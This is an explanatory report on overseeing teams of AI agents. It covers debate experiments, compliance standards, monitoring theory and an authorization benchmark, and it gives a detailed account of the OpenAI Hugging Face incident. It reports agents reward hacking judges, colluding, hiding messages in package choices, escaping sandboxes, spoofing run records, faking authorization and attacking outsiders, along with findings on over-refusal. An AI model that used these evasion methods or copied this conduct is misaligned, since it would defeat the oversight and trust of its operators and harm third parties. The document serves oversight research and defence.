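Once the agents have finished writing the manual, the operator could draw commands from it at random and run them. If a tenth of the 2,000 commands are wrong, the chance that 44 random ones all work is about 0.9⁴⁴, or 1%. But if only one is wrong, 44 checks will miss it about 98% of the time. A critic who finds the wrong command needs to show the judge only that one.

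### Experiments with untrained debaters

Irving and colleagues tested debate using a program as the judge, which had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them.

Later experiments used language. In the setup described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge quotations that the software has verified. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues found clear gains from debate in 2024 when the judge couldn't see the text. In the same year, a group led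 by Zachary Kenton found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Some of the early success may therefore have come from giving the judge hidden facts, not from better reasoning about them.

An operator checking a team can usually see the work, so the second case matters more here. Elasky and colleagues tested it on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

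| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (within noise) | 82% → 31% |
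| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (within noise) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic told it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post Elasky and colleagues rewrote in June 2026, describes the dividing line more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

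Where debate worked, it lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, but hardly changed the rate at which it rejected correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts. An operator can therefore get most of the gain from a single independent critique. Because the later rebuttals mattered so little, the experiment also didn't test the long process of narrowing down a disagreement, on which the theory depends.

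The weakest judges may do better when the agents work out their differences together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, resolve their disagreements step by step before a judge ruled. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The danger is that a judge who sees a consensus learns nothing about mistakes that both models share.

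Debate may help people more than it helps model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after the next step, which in most conditions was reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate condition and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant.

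Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group started below that, so part of its improvement may be a drift back toward chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also still too low for a final verdict. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. In a pool of debate participants, judgments with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

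Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that chance could explain), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little.

### Training against a critic

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train agents, so the more direct test is whether agents improve when they train on it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that this training made judges more accurate. Its debaters argued about texts the judge couldn't see. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had found no significant gain.

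Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged the solutions and didn't learn during training. In the comparison run, the model played Alice, who earned a reward whenever the judge accepted her answer. In the debate run, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and earned more when the judge accepted it less often. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

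Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she didn't develop this trick, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

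Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. Telling Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions wasn't enough. Late in training he rarely confirmed them, because his reward depended on rejections. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice rebut him then recovered much of the lost accuracy.

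The judge in this experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether Bob's objection was. The answer could still be right even if Bob exposed a flaw in the reasoning, so the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. This removes some of the advantage debate has in theory, where the judge only has to settle one small step.

A theorem about perfect play doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts and report that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method, and say that lack of scale doesn't fully explain it. But the result is weak evidence about current large models, because both agents began as copies of a model with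 only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

The choice of training goal matters in theory as well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers debaters that try to minimise their worst-case losses. In the worst case, the responding debater loses every round whatever it does, so this goal gives it no reason to argue well. The paper constructs an example in which such debates lead to many mistakes, but lead to few if the debaters instead minimise *regret*, which measures how much worse they do than the best strategy would have done in the same situation.

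### Debaters that share a model or an agreement

In the experiments by Elasky, Carro and Kenton and their colleagues, both debaters ran on the same model. Two copies of a model can still argue against each other. Kenton's Bob often conceded early in training, but the opposing reward trained him to stop. However, no reward can make Bob point out an error he can't detect. If the model that wrote the manual lacks the fact that Linux needs the font package, a critic running on that model probably lacks it too, and Alice wins with a faulty manual. A critic from another developer, or one that can run the commands, would have a better chance of finding the error.

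Panels of judges have a similar weakness. When Carro and colleagues let three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) proposes counting changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because an average can hide cases where discussion turned a correct majority wrong. Panels that mixed models and assigned personalities did better in Carro's experiments, though it's unclear from the design which of the two helped. Mixing models isn't always enough. In *SLMJury* (2026), no panel of judge models that discussed its verdicts beat its strongest member, and the best jury of three that voted without discussion was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than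 the best single judge.

Collusion between the debaters would do more damage than a shared blind spot. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) states that its form of debate works only if both sides really oppose each other. Suppose Bob knows about the footnotes but has agreed to protect Alice. He attacks a page that he knows is sound, the judge correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and the manual passes. The transcript looks like an honest debate that Alice won. Bob gives up his reward for that round, but may accept this if Alice returns the favour later or if both want the manual to pass. Detecting such collusion requires evidence about the agents' behaviour outside the debate.

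### Questions of taste

The dispute about the font package came down to whether a command ran. Suppose Bob objects instead that the manual is dull. He and Alice narrow the dispute to one sentence, which the judge can easily read, but two careful readers may still disagree about whether it is dull. The ruling then depends on who the judge is, and both debaters do best by learning that judge's preferences. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective fields it may be much harder for a model judge to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering.

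Debate can still settle the factual parts of such a question. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents argue over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali, and the argument depends on whether a passport will arrive in time. The passport question is factual, but the traveller still has to choose between cold and warm weather. The operator of the converter team could likewise decide in advance that the manual should use short sentences and give an example for every command. Alice and Bob can then debate whether the manual follows these rules, although neither can prove to the operator that this is the right style.

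## What counts as keeping to sandbox and network rules

An operator who wants to judge the converter's manual can at least read it, but the result may look the same whether or not the agents kept to their rules, as with the airline reservation in the opening section. An agent that tried the original converter on sample files and an agent that downloaded its source code could write identical programs.

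The verifier therefore needs evidence about the run itself. Before collecting any, the operator has to choose among at least four standards for what counts as keeping to the rules.

### Four standards and a package server

- *Containment*: no blocked action succeeded. If an agent tries to reach an outside address and the firewall stops it, the run passes.
- *No attempts*: no agent tried a forbidden action, successfully or not.
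- *Purpose*: the agents used every permitted channel only for the purpose the operator opened it for.
- *Authorization*: the agents did only what their *principal* would have authorized. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the operator.

Suppose the converter team may contact only one server, to install software packages from it. The server also accepts uploads. The agent working on footnotes uploads an empty package with the description "nested footnotes crash the parser, process them last". The agent working on tables finds the package, reads the note and changes its code.

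The run meets the containment standard because the firewall had nothing to block. It meets the no-attempts standard if the operator's policy only lists allowed addresses, but not if the policy forbids uploads. It fails the purpose standard because the operator opened the server for installing packages. Whether it meets the authorization standard depends on why the operator set up the team as it did. If the two agents may message each other anyway, few operators would mind the note. But if the operator separated them so that one could independently review the other's work, the note undermines that review.

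OpenAI reports that its agents used Artifactory, a package server, to communicate with one another in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| What an agent does | Containment | No attempts | Purpose | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a forbidden address, and the firewall blocks it | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves a note on the server for an agent it may message anyway | Pass | Pass, if the policy only lists addresses | Fail | Probably pass |
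| Leaves the same note for an agent that should review its work independently | Pass | Pass, if the policy only lists addresses | Fail | Fail |
| Installs an update that breaks the other agents' programs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The standards can't be neatly ranked from lenient to strict. The harmless note fails the purpose standard but probably passes the authorization standard, and the careless update does the opposite.

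### What a monitor can enforce

Long before language models, computer scientists worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the run ends. A *property* is the set of all runs that satisfy some requirement.

A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a run σ violates a safety property P, there is a point after which nothing can repair the violation:

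σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P.

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any continuation. "No agent contacts an outside address" is a safety property, because a later apology doesn't undo the contact. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. However a run has begun, some continuation would still satisfy it:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P,

where α is any finite beginning. "Some agent eventually reviews the footnotes code" is a liveness property, since an agent that hasn't reviewed the code yet still could. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the code stays out of the shared workspace until a review takes place, and a review does take place" combines one of each.

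Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asks which rules a monitor can enforce by watching each step of a run and halting the run just before a violation, as firewalls do. The monitor sees only one run, so it must be able to apply the rule to each run separately. It can't see future steps, so it must halt a run whose beginning is unacceptable, even if later steps might have made up for it. It must also recognise every violation after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet all these conditions.

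Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor that enforces this rule starts in a state called "no file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program.

A monitor that halts the agents can't enforce even some safety properties. "No agent waits more than ten minutes for the package server" is a safety property because a violation can't be undone once it happens, but the monitor can't enforce it because halting the agents doesn't stop time from passing. The result also applies only to monitors that halt runs. A monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

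Containment and no attempts are both safety properties, provided the operator has listed the blocked or forbidden actions. A monitor can enforce containment, since a firewall can block a connection. But a firewall registers an attempt only after the agent has made it, so a monitor can only detect attempts and stop the run from going any further.

In either case, the agents must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and the monitor has to recognise every relevant action. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. If the operator's definition of sending doesn't include uploading a package description, the monitor will permit the footnotes agent's note.

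Unlike the monitor, an operator who reads the run record afterwards can tell whether the review ever took place, because the run is over. But for some rules, the record of a single run is not enough to show whether the system kept them.

### Why one run can't show a leak

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a program that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The rule is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The program follows this rule because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second program breaks the rule by always outputting the secret. If the secret is 1 and both programs output 1, inspecting those outputs cannot show which program breaks the rule.

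Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. The classic example is *noninterference*, which requires that removing everything done by users with access to secrets would not change what other users see. Under such a rule, whether one run is acceptable depends on whether the system could also have produced another. All the information-flow rules they examined were hyperproperties, although they note that information flow has no universally accepted definition.

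Two runs are enough to show that a system has broken some of these rules, such as one requiring the same public outputs whenever the system starts from states that look the same to an outsider. A checker can run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as a single run, which turns the rule into an ordinary safety property of the pair. Other rules require every public observation to be compatible with many different secrets. No finite set of partial runs can refute such a rule, because a run that nobody has observed yet might supply the missing combination. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking and monitoring rules about several runs.

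How hard it is to detect messages passed through the package server depends on how well the agents hide them. A note in plain English would appear in the record of a single run. But the agents could agree that installing package 17 means "process footnotes last", and the record would then show only a genuine installation of a permitted package. To find the message, the operator would have to compare runs in which the footnotes agent knew different things and see whether its installations changed. Language models often act differently even when given the same information, so a difference between two runs would prove little. The operator might need dozens of reruns, each hours long.

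### Why a shared resource can carry messages

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. He notes that when a program does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence of the failure, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson lists ways to leak data that range from writing a file to hiding information in the bill. One of them uses only file locks, which stop one program from opening a file that another is writing. To send each bit, the sender either opens a file or leaves it closed. The receiver then tries to open the same file, and an error means 1 while success means 0. Two more files are used to signal when each side is ready. The programs can exchange any message this way without writing any of it to a file.

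He sorts the routes into three kinds, and a package server can offer all of them. *Storage channels* are places where one program writes and another reads, such as the package descriptions. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program has to produce anyway, such as the installation requests. *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. For example, one agent could start huge downloads at agreed times, and another could notice that the server had slowed down.

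A channel that looks narrow can still carry a useful amount of information. If an agent can choose among 1,024 harmless packages, each installation can encode 10 bits. If the other agent can see the order in which the requests arrived, a hundred installations could encode 125 characters of ordinary text, enough for the note about footnotes.

Lampson says that cutting a program off from all others would prevent leaks but is impractical. He proposes instead that the customer determine everything the program puts into a channel. For the converter team, the operator could fix the list and order of installations in advance. Enforcing this may take a lot of resources. Limiting how much a channel can carry, for instance by capping the number of installations, would take fewer. Lampson also doubts that any rigorous method can find every channel in a system of even moderate size.

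A monitor can enforce containment and detect forbidden attempts, but the purpose standard quickly runs into the difficulties that Lampson, Clarkson and Schneider describe. None of these results applies to the authorization standard, because they all assume an exact description of the acceptable runs, and an operator's unstated wishes don't provide one.

### Scoring authorization with a list

To measure authorization, researchers list, for each task, some actions that the principal did not authorize. The most thorough attempt is AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026). They built it from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned each case into a contract with three parts: the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of out-of-authorization actions.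 A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it breaks the contract if the agent performs at least one listed action. The benchmark scores these separately, so it can record that a run completed the task but broke the contract.

Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked an agent to find out why some code wouldn't compile and to consult a forum. The agent was allowed to read the forum, but the user hadn't authorized it to post. It published sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix.

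The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure. In the simulated environment, the agent is technically able to take the unauthorized action but can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers where the limits are. Four models attempted every task once at each combination of two reasoning-effort levels and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. A model judge then compared each run with the contract.

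Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. The rate among completed runs was 19.1%, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorization. Raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

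| Comparison | Share of runs out of authorization |
|---|---|
| The action causes direct harm / causes none | 17.9% / 20.8% (difference not significant) |
| A planted malicious text / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| The agent asked the user before finishing / did not ask | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Ordinary pressures include a shortcut that saves several steps, or a colleague without authority who presents an extra action as expected. These pressures led agents to break rules more often than attacks did, which matters for teams because their members constantly send each other requests. The figures on asking are harder to interpret, since runs in which agents ask may differ from other runs in other ways. Agents also tended to ask too late. In 214 of the 313 violating runs in which the agent contacted the user, it asked nothing until after the first violation.

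Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known failure and added pressure to repeat it. The 19.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents exceed their authority in everyday work, although the researchers suggest that a user can expect this in one of five delegated tasks. The violations also cluster in particular combinations of task and configuration. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, 24.3% of the combinations produced at least one violation. The figure would have been about 47% if every run had independently carried the benchmark's overall risk. An operator might therefore prevent many violations by rewriting a few troublesome instructions.

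### Three hard cases for the definition

The first difficulty is that an instruction may not mention the action. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete, and whose agent archives and deletes some of them unasked. That agent broke the instruction, because the user asked only for suggestions. In the case of the note on the package server, the instruction doesn't settle whether the action was allowed. Nobody can write the contract's third part until the operator has decided whether such notes are acceptable, and an operator who never thought of them won't have decided.

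Stating the limits in the prompt changes what a test measures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that carry out a harmless request but also do things nobody asked for. Three of four coding agents given the same request to tidy up deleted `.env.old`, a file whose name suggests old configuration settings. The paper argues that a prompt stating what the agent may touch tests only whether it can match its actions to that text, not whether it can infer the limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, reports that removing the explicit statement raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for situations that provoke such actions, found them in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model.

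When the scope is ambiguous, reviewers can agree on what an agent did and still disagree on whether it broke the rules. A human annotator and AuthorizationBench's model judge reached the same verdict about authorization on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the other three, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the performance dates from some show records. The contract forbade sending the full export, which included ticket barcodes and guest lists. The AI agent sent the dates with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator called this a violation because the user had authorized only dates, while the judge found no match with the forbidden export. The judge's verdict fits the benchmark's definition better, since only listed actions count as violations, but the annotator's may be closer to what the user wanted.

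Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this definition also causes the benchmark to miss violations that nobody listed. In a long run by a large team, unlisted actions would probably make up a much larger share.

AuthorizationBench doesn't cover rules that block the task, because it guarantees a compliant way to finish. If the converter needed a package that none of the permitted collections offered, an agent that stopped would fail the task, and one that fetched the package from elsewhere would break the contract. To cover such cases, the completion criteria would have to accept a justified report of failure or a request for an exception. A real operator might quickly approve the download, but the simulated user could not, because its instructions forbid it to extend the original authorization.

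A score that counts only violations would also favour an agent that refuses too much. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, cites two benchmarks that found models being too cautious. In one, models often refused authorized actions that looked risky. In the other, models judged proposed actions, and they wrongly held back authorized work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

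### Narrow rules or broad ones

One response to these difficulties is to narrow every rule until a program can check it. "Use the network only to install packages" would become "send only download requests, and only to this server". Every checker then reaches the same verdict, the agents can know it in advance, and a monitor can act before any damage occurs. Operators can add such rules one at a time, because Schneider points out that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules. Without such rules, judges can disagree, as on ProgramBench's panel, where five called an agent's reading of library code a violation and four did not. The figures for Claude Code also support narrow rules. Rules that agents can follow by matching text spoil a test of judgement, but they suit an operator, whose aim is to keep agents within the limits.

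A narrow rule, however, rarely matches the one the operator had in mind. It may rule out harmless work, or it may be so loose that an agent can follow it and still do something the operator would never have approved, which is the specification gap again. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, and that the strictest possible rule permits no runs.

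The case for broad rules is that they cover actions nobody foresaw. A judge who knows that the server is for installing packages can object to the note about footnotes without having foreseen it. Zhang and colleagues point out that people give agents authority in ordinary language, whose meaning depends on context. More than a third of the violations they found occurred in tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm, so a rule against harmful actions would have missed them.

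It is much less certain how reliably a judge can apply a broad rule. The agreement on 97 of 100 runs doesn't settle it, because that judge had a list of forbidden actions to look for. Without a list, disputes like the one over the show dates would probably be more common. A verdict after the run also comes too late to stop a message from leaving the sandbox.

An operator can set strict rules for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending data out of the sandbox or deleting files, because a false alarm there does less harm than a violation. The rules can be looser for actions that the operator can inspect and reverse. When a judge or an agent raises a doubtful case, the operator can decide it and add the decision to the policy.

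The operator could easily prevent most of the problem with the package server by blocking only uploads and giving the agents a message channel that the harness records, so they don't need to leave notes. The agents could still encode messages in their choice of packages. How much effort to put into preventing that depends on why the operator would want to keep the agents apart, and there is no reason to separate most of a converter team.

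## Checking whether a run kept to its rules

Once the operator of the converter team has decided what the rules mean, someone has to check whether the agents followed them. A network boundary can block forbidden connections while the agents work, and a record stored out of their reach can preserve what they did. Model reviewers can read that record, and people can investigate whatever looks wrong. Each check relies on the ones before it, since investigators can't review actions that weren't recorded. At OpenAI in July 2026, the boundary failed, some records contained false entries, the model reviewers weren't running, and staff didn't recognise the early warnings.

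### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could still install software from a shared package server, Artifactory.

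Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the package server. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They broke into its production systems and downloaded private code.

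According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

The agents soon worked out the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only whether a flag was right. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the grader would also check how they got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this check worked, so that they could fool it.

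The grader would therefore have falsely accepted cheating, but the agents believed it was stricter, which gave them a reason to falsify their records. An operator who does check how agents reached a result should expect some of them to try to falsify their records too.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack, as its own chronology shows.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
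|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the board meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | The package server had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorized | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also erased the board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
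| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests linked to the package server | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to the attack the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The responders in June had most of the necessary information, but both they and the people who rebuilt the server in July treated the problem as one of network security. They closed the hole, but the agents still tended to look for ways to contact each other and had a new board the day after the evaluations resumed.

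The attack slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### The network boundary

A firewall compares each connection with a list of permitted addresses. Its log can show which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent, but not why. If one agent left a note for another on the converter team's package server, the note would look much like a download in the log.

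At OpenAI, the package server also gave the agents a way out of the sandbox. It had internet access so that it could fetch new packages, and the agents found ways to make it send other requests for them. A boundary therefore has to cover every service the agents can reach and everything those services can reach. If the agents need only a few packages, the operator could copy them into the sandbox beforehand and disconnect the server from the internet.

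Blocked attempts are worth reading because they can precede successful ones. OpenAI lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, two days before the first successful one. An operator who checked only for successful forbidden connections would have seen no problem on 6 July.

OpenAI has since tightened the boundary. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company should now train its most advanced models inside virtual machines, without live internet access and behind further network barriers. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI can close any hole they find, but they may miss one that a later model might find.

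No boundary can stop an agent from misusing a connection that the operator has allowed. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes how this happened in late July 2026. AISI set seven models a security challenge on simulated networks and gave them internet access to download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

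In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code.

None of the agents escaped its sandbox, so all 122 runs would pass the containment standard of the previous section. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. A checker can therefore identify these actions as violations only by judging what AISI would have authorized.

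AISI found out on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, because a general security monitor flagged data that one agent was sending out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then found the other cases by scanning and reading the run records. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

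### Records that the agents cannot write

A run record is better evidence than an agent's own report only if the agent can't control what goes into it. Some of the agents in July developed a technique that made the record show one command while the sandbox ran another.

Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such falsification in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 run records they examined, or about 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments like this one. A careful falsification would be harder to detect, so the true share could be higher.

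OpenAI's account is more reassuring. The company acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts conflict unless the investigators received a different log, or OpenAI counts only changes to entries the system had already stored.

Preventing agents from altering stored entries requires a different safeguard from preventing them from creating false ones. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines OpenAI published in September for training advanced models recommend keeping run records in write-once storage. This prevents agents from changing an existing entry, which several agents wanted to do in July, though the investigators found no case in which one succeeded. It doesn't prevent them from adding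 a false entry. To prevent that, the part of the harness that runs commands and records the results has to be somewhere the agents' own code can't reach.

A second record, made by a different system, makes a run record harder to falsify. If the run record shows that an agent installed a package, the package server's log should show a matching download. To match the two, the operator must be able to tell the agents apart and know when each action took place. OpenAI's agents shared a single login to the package server until the July rebuild, and the run records the investigators received had no times for individual actions.

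OpenAI also discovered its part in the attack through matching records. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. The agents would have had to falsify evidence at both companies to hide the connection.

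Agents may later gain access to places they cannot reach today. Axios reports that on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An operator therefore needs to test the protection of the records as thoroughly as the network boundary. The simplest rule for these tests is that agents must not be able to write the evidence used to judge them.

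### Automated review of actions and reasoning

Many of the run records from July are millions of words or word fragments long, so a model has to do most of the reading. It can examine an agent's tool calls and its *chain of thought*, the text in which the agent reasons before it acts.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions don't make clear. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it was using a leaked credential against a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". An operator needs this kind of evidence, which firewall logs don't contain, to judge whether an agent used a permitted connection for the wrong purpose.

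OpenAI already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents in July, but not on these evaluations. It has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

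This probably overstates how well the system would have done at the time. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the types of behaviour in this incident, so the monitor was tested on a case that had helped improve it. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network setting. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one success doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many violations the system missed.

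The expanded system has three layers. First, *activation probes* check the model's internal calculations for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool calls. Finally, investigative agents can read the whole run record and decide whether a person should intervene.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only as long as the model writes down what it plans to do. The agents in July mostly did. They worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, although a grader with the full record could have read that too. Later models may be less open, and training could be a cause. If the grader that assigns rewards penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. The September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders.

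Reviewers also need to know who is allowed to authorize what. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, writing that authorization had arrived. A reviewer that accepted that claim would conclude that the agent had waited for permission, although no person had given any.

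A reviewer can spot some violations only by comparing several agents. The first message that OpenAI found on the earlier board, from 12 May, was a request for a missing file. In the record of a single run, this looks like a harmless failure to complete a task, but it becomes a sign of forbidden communication once other agents start answering.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue after finding out what the agents were doing. Under OpenAI's new procedure, people who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

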